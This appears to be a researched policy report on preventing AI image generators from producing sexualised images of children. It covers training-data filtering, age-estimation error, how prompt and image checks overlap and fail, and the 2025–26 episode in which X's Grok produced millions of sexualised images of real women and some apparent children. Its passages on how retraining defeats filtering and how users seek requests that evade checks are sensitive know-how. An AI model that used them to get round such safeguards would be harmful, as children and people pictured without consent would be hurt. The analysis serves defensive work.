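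Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. Thorn, however, recommends this filtering only to developers of open models and rates its expected effect as "significant". Thorn may still be right about accidental results, which the study didn't measure. A lower *r* makes a bad result less likely for someone who makes one innocent request, even if a determined abuser can get around the filtering. But a developer can't defend releasing an open-weight model by citing the filtering as a barrier to deliberate misuse.

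### Mothers and playgrounds

Filtering out images of children also removes whatever else those images show. In nearly every comparison, models trained on filtered data scored about as well on a standard measure of image quality as models trained on unfiltered data. But this measure averages over many subjects and can easily hide a problem with one of them, so the researchers separately checked "playground", "mother" and "woman", three subjects that often appear with children.

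The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, but the filtered CC3M model wasn't. This is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter removed most playground pictures. CC3M has plenty of pictures without people, including empty playgrounds.

The models became slightly better at drawing mothers, perhaps because the training pictures contained fewer children that could be wrongly associated with the word "mother". But with both datasets, the mothers looked older. In the LAION-Face model, mothers and women in general were also more likely to come out as paintings or other stylised pictures than as photographs. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't test this formally.

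The researchers wondered whether false alarms were to blame, since the filter had removed so many harmless pictures. A more precise filter corrected the ages of the mothers and the style of the women in the LAION-Face model. In the CC3M model, though, it led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers, neither of which had been a problem before. Some of the damage therefore seems to come from removing images of children at all, which a better detector can't fix.

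A larger dataset should help the model depict playgrounds, because more pictures of them would survive the filter. It wouldn't necessarily correct how the model depicts mothers. If the filter removes pictures of young mothers with toddlers and keeps those of older women with grown-up daughters, the model will learn to depict mothers as older, however large the dataset is. These harms are far less serious than child abuse, but they matter to a company deciding whether to filter, particularly if filtering provides little protection.

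### Do the results apply to commercial models?

Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex than a child in glasses, and that they can't confirm how well one predicts the other. The substitute also probably makes the filter look less effective than it is. Many children wear glasses, so some of the pictures the filter missed must have shown a child in glasses, and the filtered models may have partly learned the combination from those pictures instead of assembling it. A dataset free of CSAM would have no pictures of the illegal combination, so a model would have to assemble it from separate parts, which may well take more attempts.

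Other differences suggest that filtering would be less effective for commercial models. The test models were tiny by commercial standards and were trained on only a few million or a few tens of millions of images. At the same recall, filtering leaves more images of children in a larger dataset, and a larger model is better at combining what it has learned. The researchers therefore regard their CC3M figure of 12 as an upper bound on the difficulty for larger models. This bound is hard to accept for CSAM itself, because it assumes that the substitute is as hard to produce as CSAM.

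The researchers also tested only one model design, from 2022. They expect filtering to work similarly with newer designs because it changes the training data, not the network, which is plausible but untested. They did not study image editing either. When a user uploads a photograph of a child, the photograph supplies the child's appearance, so leaving children out of the training data may achieve even less for editing.

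The doubts about the substitute matter mainly for closed models. The result for open-weight models is more reliable because it depends on whether retraining can restore a missing concept, and the test with the cartoon character showed that it can, even when the filter has removed every relevant image. That conclusion would fail only if a retrained model were much worse at combining concepts in the illegal case than in the harmless one.

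### Filtering as one layer

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering alone, but a closed provider would normally combine it with checks on requests and finished pictures. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply. As an invented example, suppose that half of all attempts succeed against an unfiltered model, that filtering the training data cuts this to 23%, and that the later checks miss one bad result in a hundred. Adding this modest layer of filtering lowers the overall success rate from 0.5% to 0.23% and raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from about 600 to about 1,300. The extra 700 attempts give the provider more time to notice a pattern and close the account.

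The layers may not be independent. If filtered models tend to produce older-looking teenagers, and the later checks are worst at recognising older teenagers, the layers together will do less than the multiplication suggests. Creţu and colleagues call for research on such combinations, and on which pictures a model learns from when it learns to draw children. It may learn very little from a distant figure on a beach. If so, a developer could concentrate on removing the pictures that matter and lose fewer pictures of playgrounds.

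Matching training data against lists of known abuse images costs little and has no real drawback for users, so every developer should do it. Removing all images of children is a harder choice. A provider of a closed model might reasonably accept some odd-looking images of mothers in return for a few hundred more failed attempts at misuse, or might decide that the same money would achieve more if spent on better checks of generated images.

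## Checking requests, uploaded photos and finished images

A closed service can check every request when it arrives, whatever its model learned in training. Suppose a father uploads a photograph of his daughter in a school play and asks an image generator to replace the stage curtain with a forest. The request is innocent, but the service cannot determine that in advance.

### One request from start to finish

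In ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI first runs a language model over the text of each request, before it reaches the image generator, and refuses the request if it appears to break policy. Stopping a bad request at this point takes the least computing, because no image has been generated yet. The wording is also the best evidence of what the user wants, but a request such as "replace the curtain with a forest" doesn't show who is in the uploaded photograph.

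The service then checks the photograph. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes using hash matching to find known abuse images, a classifier from Thorn to find new ones, and another classifier to predict whether an upload shows a realistic child. These checks can establish that the girl is a child, which her father didn't mention, but not what he wants done with the picture, so OpenAI also analyses the photograph and his request together. When this generator launched in March 2025, the father's request would have been refused because OpenAI didn't allow any edits to realistic photographs of children.

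If the request passes, the model makes the picture, and training can add some protection at this stage too. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a "thinking" mode that reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. When OpenAI tried prompts designed to produce violations, 6.7% of the images from this mode broke OpenAI's policies, compared with 22.0% in standard mode.

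The last check is on the finished picture, before the user sees it. Only this check can catch something that nobody asked for, such as a change to the girl's costume. It works better when it also uses the uploaded photo and the request, because the finished picture doesn't record a real person's age.

If any check finds a violation, the provider refuses the request and sometimes takes further action. When an upload matches a known abuse image, OpenAI rejects it, bans the account and reports the match to NCMEC. If there is evidence of ongoing abuse, OpenAI says its staff investigate further and send NCMEC an additional report for priority handling. Account history is useful because an ambiguous request is more suspicious after thirty similar ones, and checks on a single request can't take that into account. Providers have to keep retesting their checks because some users search for requests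 that get past them.

### What the system cards report

OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce images that break its policies. For sexual content, the main model and its checks let a prohibited image through in 0.52% of cases, compared with 2.07% for version 2.0. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe images shown, including this one, was statistically significant. The percentages fit a test of only 193 prompts, in which the new system failed once and the old one four times. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

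The "sexual" category doesn't separate images of minors from images of adults. OpenAI mentions several sets of tests for high-risk categories involving minors but publishes no results from them. The legal risks of testing may explain part of this omission. They don't explain why the 2.0 and 2.5 cards have no figures for wrongful refusals, since a developer can measure those with lawful requests.

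In March 2025, OpenAI published results from a test of 364 sexual prompts written by people. Adding the chat model's refusals to the other checks cut unsafe results from 2.9% to 2.1% and raised wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%, or roughly three fewer unsafe images and ten more wrongful refusals. OpenAI doesn't say what those three images would have shown. The trade was clearly worth making if they were sexual images of minors, but it may not have been if they were tame pictures of adults.

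Wrongful refusals were much rarer, at 0.7%, in a test meant to resemble real use. However, 6.8% of the results in that test were unsafe, more than in the adversarial tests, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The test covered all of OpenAI's policies and used only text prompts, so its results don't cover edits to photographs of children.

Google publishes less detail. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) lists child sexual abuse material among the content its policies aim to prevent. It names four kinds of safety evaluation, including one by evaluators outside the development team, but gives no results. The card does report a score, with a margin of error, for the model's ability to edit doodles. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) have nearly identical safety sections, also without numbers.

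Google DeepMind says on its page for Nano Banana 2, the popular name for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, that its evaluations cover child safety. Google has since released Nano Banana 2.1, which its Google Pics app began using in November (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). Google's checks may be as good as OpenAI's or better, but outsiders can't tell from these cards.

### Estimating age from a face

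Many of these checks depend on whether someone looks under 18. Age-estimation software learns from photographs of people whose ages are known, then predicts the age of a new face. NIST, the US standards agency, tests algorithms that companies submit voluntarily. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) uses mean absolute error as its main measure, which is the average gap between estimated and actual age. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that the best algorithm for South Asian women in February 2026 had an average error of 2.5 years.

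An error of that size matters little for a toddler or a pensioner, but it makes a 17-year-old hard to distinguish from a 19-year-old. Shops have the same difficulty when they sell alcohol, so many ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25. This practice is called Challenge 25. In NIST's test of it, a false positive is a person aged 14 to 17 whose estimated age is over 25. In 2024 the false positive rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on photographs from immigration applications, according to Biometric Update. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

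The table gives an invented example of how the choice of threshold affects minors and adults. In this example, age estimates are correct on average, and their errors follow a bell curve and average 2.5 years in size.

| Estimated age needed to count as an adult | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 22-year-olds treated as minors | 30-year-olds treated as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 10% | Almost none |
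| 21 | 10% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 83% | 6% |

A 22-year-old asked for proof of age in a shop can show a driving licence with little inconvenience, but the person in an uploaded photograph usually can't, so the image generator refuses the request.

OpenAI's 2025 classifier shows a similar trade-off. OpenAI set it to label borderline cases as children, and it found 97% of the 1,113 test pictures that showed a realistic child. But it recognised only 77.6% of the adults as adults. Since it identified 99% of the realistic people as people, it must have labelled about one adult in five as a child. The 97% is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the children's ages, and small children would be much easier to identify than 17-year-olds.

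NIST's photographs, which include visa and immigration pictures, police mugshots and webcam images from border crossings, are also tidier than most uploads. The border images often have poor lighting or a turned head, but in the immigration application photos people faced the camera without glasses, against a plain background. An algorithm that does well on NIST's photographs may do worse on a snapshot taken at a party.

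NIST can compare an age estimate with a person's date of birth, but a generated face has no date of birth. A writer might describe a character as a 40-year-old teacher and get a picture of someone who looks 16, or generate an adult elf with a childlike face. A developer can measure whether its classifier agrees with human viewers, but viewers disagree with each other, especially about drawings. OpenAI's age classifier sorts only realistic people into adults and children, so cartoons depend on other checks, such as OpenAI's classifier for sexual content involving minors.

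It makes sense to judge a finished picture by how old the person looks, because the picture may circulate without the description. This will sometimes block a picture that its maker meant to show an adult.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Precision falls sharply when prohibited requests are very rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are prohibited, and its check has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

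- Prohibited requests caught: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Prohibited requests missed: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- Harmless requests flagged: 9,999,000 × 0.005 = 49,995
- Share of flags that are correct: 950 ÷ (950 + 49,995) ≈ 1.9%

This error rate may be acceptable for blocking, since one harmless request in 200 fails and most of those users can try again. But a flag would be a terrible basis for accusing anyone. If a service reported every flag to the police, more than 98% of the reports would concern harmless requests, and officers would have to find the 950 real cases among more than 50,000 reports.

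Human review helps, but it is slow and unpleasant. At one minute per flag, these 50,945 flags would take about 850 hours. Reviewers who see 98 harmless items in every hundred may also come to expect harmless items and miss some harmful ones. To make half the flags correct at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from one in 200 to about one in 10,500.

A second automatic check can reduce the number of flagged requests that people need to review. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent, it confirms about 900 of the prohibited requests and only 250 of the harmless ones, so 78% of the remaining flags are correct. However, it wrongly clears nearly 50 prohibited requests that the first check had caught. A provider can avoid most of the harm from these misses by blocking whatever the first check flags, and considering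 a report only when the second check and a human reviewer both confirm the flag.

The number of flags on an account can mislead. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, someone who makes 200 harmless requests has about a 63% chance of at least one flag, so a single flag is poor grounds for a ban. Repeated flags are better evidence, but some users trigger more false alarms than others. A children's swimwear retailer or a paediatric nurse may set off the same check every working day, so reviewers need to see the requests as well as the number of flags.

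A confirmed match with a known abuse image is strong evidence, whereas a classifier's flag on an ambiguous prompt that produced no image is much weaker. Reports would be more useful to investigators if they stated which kind of check triggered them and whether a person had looked at the material. Those details could have prevented the confusion over Amazon's reports.

### When several checks fail on the same cases

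Providers often describe their checks as layers, which suggests that each one catches much of what the others miss. The 2.0 card, unusually, gives enough detail to test this. OpenAI measured how many policy-breaking images its prompt check and its image check would each have caught. The last row of the table shows how many images both checks would have missed if their errors had been independent.

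| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke policy | 685 | 464 |
| Image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| At least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Both checks missed | 27 images | 58 images |
| Both would miss if independent | 20 images | 56 images |

The prompt and image checks missed only a few more of the same images than independent checks would have, seven in standard mode and two in thinking mode. They complement each other fairly well, probably because the prompt check works mainly from words and the image check from a picture.

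The checks overlapped much more with the model's own training. Thinking mode cut the share of policy-breaking images by about 70%, from 22.0% to 6.7%. If the checks had worked as well as in standard mode, about 0.26% of all the images would have been undetected violations that users could have seen. The actual figure was 0.84%, hardly better than the 0.87% in standard mode. Training probably removed the obvious violations, which the checks would have caught anyway, and left the difficult ones.

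These figures cover all of OpenAI's policies, from gore to politics, and the overlap could differ for images of minors. There is reason to expect it to be larger, because many of the decisions depend on the same uncertain judgement of age. Two checks that estimate age from a face will tend to make the same mistake about a mature-looking 16-year-old. OpenAI also uses one safety model to check both uploads and finished pictures, so a weakness in that model could affect both stages.

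An AI grader decided which images broke policy, by a consensus of ten judgements. If the grader and the safety model both mistook a 16-year-old for an adult, that image would be left out of the 685 judged to break policy, and the measured recall would be too high. Human graders, or photographs of consenting people whose ages are known, would test borderline cases better.

Adding a check that uses different information therefore helps more than adding another of the same kind. Account history and hash matching, for example, don't depend on how old a face looks.

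### What over-blocking costs

Most of the public evidence on wrongful refusals is anecdotal. *Nano Banana Pro*, a complaint on Google's developer forum by someone in the lingerie and sleepwear business, describes weeks of refusals for ordinary product pictures. *Image Generation Mistakenly Flags 90% of all images as "Inappropriate"*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, describes an app that couldn't use pictures of burgers, fries and a map, apparently because a filter had flagged them. Such complaints show that errors happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since few people write to a forum when a filter works.

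A retailer whose request is refused can pay for a photo shoot instead, so it loses mostly money and time. A refusal can be more upsetting for a parent who has to wonder whether an innocent holiday photograph has led to a report. Frequent refusals may also drive lawful users to services with fewer checks, which would then have more customers and less reason to improve.

Age estimation misjudges some groups of adults more often than others. In NIST's May 2026 results, one algorithm's false negative rate, the share of people over the age threshold whom it placed below it, was 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. These were among the best results so far, according to Biometric Update, which doesn't give the ages or threshold involved. Another algorithm might misjudge women more often, so a provider needs to test its own.

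How much an age check restricts legitimate users depends largely on what it triggers. OpenAI's launch rule blocked every edit to a photograph that seemed to show a child, so an adult misclassified as a child couldn't even change the background of a portrait. A service could instead apply its cautious threshold only when a request or picture is sexual or revealing. A 22-year-old who looks 17 would then face few restrictions, and the father could get his forest picture. But protection would depend more heavily on recognising sexualised content, which is difficult when a picture contains no nudity.

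## How Grok's safeguards failed in 2025 and 2026

When OpenAI launched photo editing in ChatGPT in March 2025, it refused every edit to a realistic photograph of a child. X, Elon Musk's social network, was much less cautious. On 29 December 2025 it introduced a feature for altering photographs with Grok, the chatbot developed by Musk's AI company xAI, and people soon used it to make sexualised images of women and children. (SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026. The AI business now calls itself SpaceXAI, but many reports keep the old name.)

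### From launch to restriction

The problem started before the launch. In August 2025 xAI added an adult-content mode to Grok's own website, and requests for Grok to undress people on X increased throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics.

The product's design made such requests easy. Grok has an account on X, and anyone can call on it in a reply to someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned this account between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post, and at least a quarter of all the posts asked for an image. Users didn't need the agreement of whoever had posted the original photograph. Grok published the result on X, whereas most chatbots show an image only to the user who asked for it. AI Forensics points out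 that simple requests worked, so users didn't have to get around any safeguards.

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture of himself that Grok had altered, and interest surged. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

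It is unclear when xAI acknowledged the problem. According to AI Forensics, Grok's account apologised on 28 December for sexualised images of two girls. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* dates a post admitting "lapses in safeguards" to early January. If the first date is right, X launched the editing feature a day after a public warning about this kind of failure. But the chatbot generates the posts on Grok's account, so neither post is necessarily a considered statement by xAI.

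By 6 January, the images had provoked a worldwide reaction, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026). X's first restriction, on 9 January (8 January in some accounts), limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. This was a weak measure because verified users had already been making 22% of the images, according to AI Forensics, and that share of the output would have continued if they had carried on as before. Quartz also reported that people who didn't pay could still edit images on X.

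Under the second restriction, which X announced on 14 January, Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, according to Holyrood. Around half of the images in Bouchaud's sample had shown people in minimal attire, but by 13–14 January AI Forensics put the share below 10%. The fall began before the announcement or coincided with it, so X may have changed its filters earlier than it said. X was able to reduce these images sharply on its own site within about two weeks of the launch.

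### Estimating the number of images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It judged 12,995 of them to be sexualised, including 101 that seemed to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's table, which scales these counts to about 4.6 million images and arrives at 3,002,712 sexualised images and 23,338 of children. (Musk's company had sued the CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.)

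These totals look more exact than they are, especially the one for children. Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X, so a few more or fewer children in the sample would change the total by hundreds. For a small count in a large random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 times the square root of the count:

- Range for the sample: 101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 81 to 121 images
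- Lower end for X as a whole: 81 × 231 ≈ 19,000
- Upper end for X as a whole: 121 × 231 ≈ 28,000

The estimate of 3 million is much steadier, because it rests on nearly 13,000 images. Its margin of error is only about 1%.

Besides sampling error, the estimate could be wrong because images were misclassified. The CCDH used AI to help sort the images, and its staff reviewed those that appeared to show someone under 18, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. The review was essential because so few images in the sample showed children. Software with a false positive rate of 0.5% would have wrongly flagged about 100 pictures, as many as the CCDH's final count. But staff who review only flagged images can't find the ones that the software missed. If it missed one in five, the best estimate would be about 29,000, which is above the top of the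 range given for sampling error. The reviewers also had to judge age by eye, and could have mistaken a young adult for a child or an older teenager for an adult.

### Sexualised images and illegal images

The CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position or in revealing clothing, including swimwear. A picture of a child can meet this standard without meeting the legal definition of CSAM, and nobody assessed whether the 101 images met that definition. According to Newswav, the CCDH didn't examine the original photographs, the users' requests or whether anyone had consented. Some of the originals may have been just as revealing.

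Some writers confuse sexualised images with illegal ones. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 CSAM images. The CCDH's figure is a central estimate of sexualised images, not a minimum. The number a court would consider illegal is unknown and probably lower.

It is unlikely to be zero, though. On 8 January, the Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that the foundation's analysts had found criminal images of children on a dark web forum. The analysts did judge these images against the law, but the evidence that Grok made them was the forum users' claims.

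Musk wrote on 14 January that he was aware of "literally zero" naked images of minors from Grok. His statement covered only nudity and only what he knew, so it doesn't contradict the CCDH. It also doesn't answer the concern, which was never limited to nudity.

### Why the three counts differ

Conger and colleagues and Bouchaud made their own counts at about the same time as the CCDH.

| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
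|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images analysed | 29 December–8 January | 1–7 January | 25 December–1 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What the main figure counts | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | Images of people in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million | None |
| Images of apparent children | 101 sexualised | No separate figure | 30 in minimal attire |

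The gap between 3 million and 1.8 million seems to be mostly because Conger and colleagues counted only images of women. Newswav reports that almost 2 million of the CCDH's images showed women, which is close to their total. Conger and colleagues also used a deliberately conservative method, counting an image only if one AI model detected a woman and another detected sexual content. If each model detected 90% of the relevant images, and their errors were independent, the two together would find only 81% of the sexualised images of women. The journalists checked a selection of the results by hand.

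The difference in the number of children is harder to explain. Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the CCDH's 0.5%, and chance alone can't account for a gap that large. The dates probably matter, because most of Bouchaud's sample predates the surge that followed Musk's post, and users may have been asking for different things. The definitions also differ, since an image can be sexualised without minimal attire. Finally, Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and checked by hand only the images it flagged, so the count missed any child the model misclassified as an adult.

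Bouchaud also reports that 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. This figure includes children in ordinary clothes and 18-year-olds, who are adults, so multiplying it by 4.6 million would not give a valid estimate of abuse.

These differences don't affect the main finding that sexualised images were a large part of what people used Grok for on X, since even the lowest share is 41%. For comparison, Conger and colleagues note that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

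### What stayed online

The restrictions on new images did not remove existing ones. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible in posts on X, according to Holyrood. If the sample is typical, that would be about 6,700 images across the site, though this estimate is rough because it is based on a count of only 29. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the CCDH could still access some of the image files directly after the posts had been removed.

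X's restrictions also did not cover Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to the first study, found more explicit material there than on X. As late as 19 January, AI Forensics was still finding AI-generated images and videos of people it suspected were minors, which it passed to French regulators and a French hotline.

Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January and again at the end of the month. They found that its public account was producing fewer sexualised images than before, but that the chatbot still made them even when told that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. X and xAI didn't answer detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

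The same weakness was visible in June, when WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) found explicit images and videos of celebrities and at least one politician among Grok's public creations. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) puts the number in the dozens and says SpaceX had estimated Grok-related legal risks at more than €460 million in documents for its stock-market launch. WIRED's findings show that xAI hadn't reliably stopped sexual deepfakes of real people, but because they concern adults, they don't show how Grok was treating photographs of children by then.

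### Blocks and investigations

Governments could act fastest by blocking access. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok by 12 January, and Quartz reported that the Philippines was preparing to do the same. Indonesia soon lifted its block, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. A national block puts pressure on a company, but it doesn't stop people in other countries from editing a child's photograph.

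Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The questions in its launch statement (Ofcom, 2026) included whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom audited X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices.

On 14 October Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access to harmful content on X to concentrate on illegal content, which includes CSAM. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) explains that some accounts without proof of age had been able to see pornography on X, and that X had fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has not issued a provisional or final decision, but plans another update before the end of the year.

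The European Commission opened its own investigation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 26 January. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land adds that X may have been required to send the Commission a special risk report before deploying Grok's new functions. On 3 December, Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome.

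### The Doe lawsuit and xAI's response

On 26 August 2026 a survivor of child sexual abuse, using the name Jane Doe 1, sued xAI in a federal court in California. She alleges that Grok used decades-old images of her abuse to generate new material, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026). The complaint also alleges that xAI trained Grok on such images. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that Doe wants to represent thousands of other victims and is asking for damages and court orders to prevent further harm. No court has ruled on these claims.

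In one of the earlier cases, three Tennessee teenagers allege that AI tools turned pictures of children into CSAM (Michigan Public, 2026). Two more plaintiffs joined their suit in July, and it now also names Stability AI. Doe's original images, by contrast, were already illegal, and hotlines have had digital fingerprints of them for years. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used these fingerprints to identify AI-generated images of her on X, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*.

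A court will need to separate two allegations: that someone used Grok to alter an existing abuse image, and that xAI trained Grok on it. A hash match would be better evidence of alteration than of training, because hash matching rarely recognises a completely new picture. In the complaint, the training claim rests partly on Grok's terms of service, under which anything on X is allegedly training material. Those terms would show that xAI could have collected the images, but not that it did, or that no filter removed them first.

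Neither xAI nor SpaceX responded to requests for comment on Doe's case. Musk has publicly put the responsibility on users. He wrote in January that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that people who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded such content. X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation.

xAI has since taken this argument to court. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accuses of making CSAM with Grok, the first case of its kind, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI argues that its terms of service oblige him to cover the cost of his victims' lawsuits against the company, as Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* explains. Someone who deliberately makes such an image is certainly to blame for it. But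 his guilt doesn't settle whether xAI should have refused the request, and a contract between the two of them can't settle what either owes a child who never signed it.

### Which safeguards could have acted

Testing before the launch would probably have exposed the problem. Simple requests worked on photographs of adults, so xAI's staff could have tried them on pictures of consenting colleagues, with little legal risk. The requests users were already making in December were a further warning.

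Once the feature was live, a check on uploaded photographs could have blocked edits to pictures of children. OpenAI's age classifier found 97% of the children in its 2025 test. At that rate, about 700 of the estimated 23,000 images would have got through. The real number would probably have been higher, since most of the examples Bouchaud found involved teenagers, whose ages are hardest to judge. The rule X adopted on 14 January is better in this respect because it bars putting any real person in revealing clothing, so it applies even if the service mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult.

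Checking finished pictures was especially important for Grok because it then published them on X. X could have slowed the spread of sexualised images by showing each picture only to the person who asked for it, or by holding doubtful ones for review.

Suspending accounts could have helped with the heaviest users. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial share of the abuse it recorded on 7 January. But the 20,000 images in Bouchaud's sample came from 8,500 users, so suspending a few hundred accounts wouldn't have been enough. Hash matching of uploads is the obvious safeguard against the known abuse images in Doe's complaint. X describes using it in its own risk reports, so if Doe's first allegation is true, the court will want to know why it failed or whether it covered Grok.

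The Centre for Information Resilience also argues that basic safeguards work, since abuse of ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana has been far less visible. That is plausible, but those tools don't publish their pictures on a social network, so some of the difference may be because outsiders see less of the abuse. The fall in abusive images on X in mid-January is stronger evidence that safeguards work.

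### Was the existing law enough?

Vergnolle argues that Europe needs to enforce its existing rules more than it needs new ones, which is largely right for the images on X. The DSA already required X to assess the risks of its service, yet none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, and one called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". The Commission could have objected to the missing assessment before the launch. Outsiders might also have noticed the danger sooner, but Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused to give AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, data for a study of sexualised images in 2025. Most of the damage on X was done before the investigations opened in January.

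The argument is weaker for Grok's own website and app. Ofcom (2026) announced on 3 February that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service, because of a gap in the Online Safety Act's coverage of chatbots. AI Forensics found a similar gap in the DSA. The UK's offence of creating an intimate image of someone without consent took effect only on 6 February, although making an indecent image of a child was already a crime. X tightened restrictions on its public service, but journalists kept finding sexual deepfakes on the standalone one, over which regulators had much less power.

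Newer laws address the tools themselves. The EU's ban on supplying these tools doesn't depend on where an image appears, but it has applied only since 2 December 2026. Minnesota has passed a ban on nudification technology with fines of $500,000 per violation, and Musk sued the state's attorney general in July, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment, according to CyberScoop.

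## Idealised and sexualised images and adolescent body image

The case for restricting idealised images, or sexualised images of adults, depends on how they affect the adolescents who see them. Psychologists have studied these effects for decades, first in magazines and on television, and now mostly on social media. Most surveys find that adolescents who use image-based media more are slightly less happy with their bodies, but researchers disagree about how much of this difference the images cause.

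### From seeing an image to disliking one's body

Body dissatisfaction means negative thoughts and feelings about one's own body. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires that ask, for example, how often someone feels ashamed of how they look. It is common among adolescents. Across 26 countries, an average of 48% of adolescent girls and 31% of boys were dissatisfied with their weight, according to *Processing Body Image on Social Media* (Mahon and Hevey, 2021).

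The usual explanation is that idealised images contribute to body dissatisfaction in several steps. For example, a fourteen-year-old boy who follows a fitness influencer might compare his own arms with those in the pictures. After a while he adopts the muscular body as his own goal, which psychologists call internalisation. He starts to self-objectify, judging his body mainly by how it looks to others and checking it in mirrors and photographs. Because he can't match the pictures, he becomes dissatisfied with his body, and he may then diet or exercise to excess.

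This account combines two theories. In the tripartite influence model, pressure from media, peers and parents leads to body dissatisfaction through comparison and internalisation. Objectification theory adds that people learn to see themselves as objects to look at when they often see others treated that way. The order of the steps is uncertain. Kvardova, Machackova and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, point out that internalisation may come before comparison, since someone who already wants a certain body has more reason to compare.

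Each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Seeing the ideal | A record of the pictures each adolescent saw, since hours online say little about content |
| Comparison | Experiments that show idealised or neutral pictures to randomly chosen adolescents, then ask whether they compared themselves |
| Internalisation | Repeated questionnaires in which exposure rises first and internalisation later |
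| Self-objectification | Experiments for brief changes, repeated questionnaires for lasting ones |
| Body dissatisfaction | Studies in which the earlier steps change before dissatisfaction does |
| Eating problems | Several years of follow-up with many participants, because eating disorders are fairly rare |

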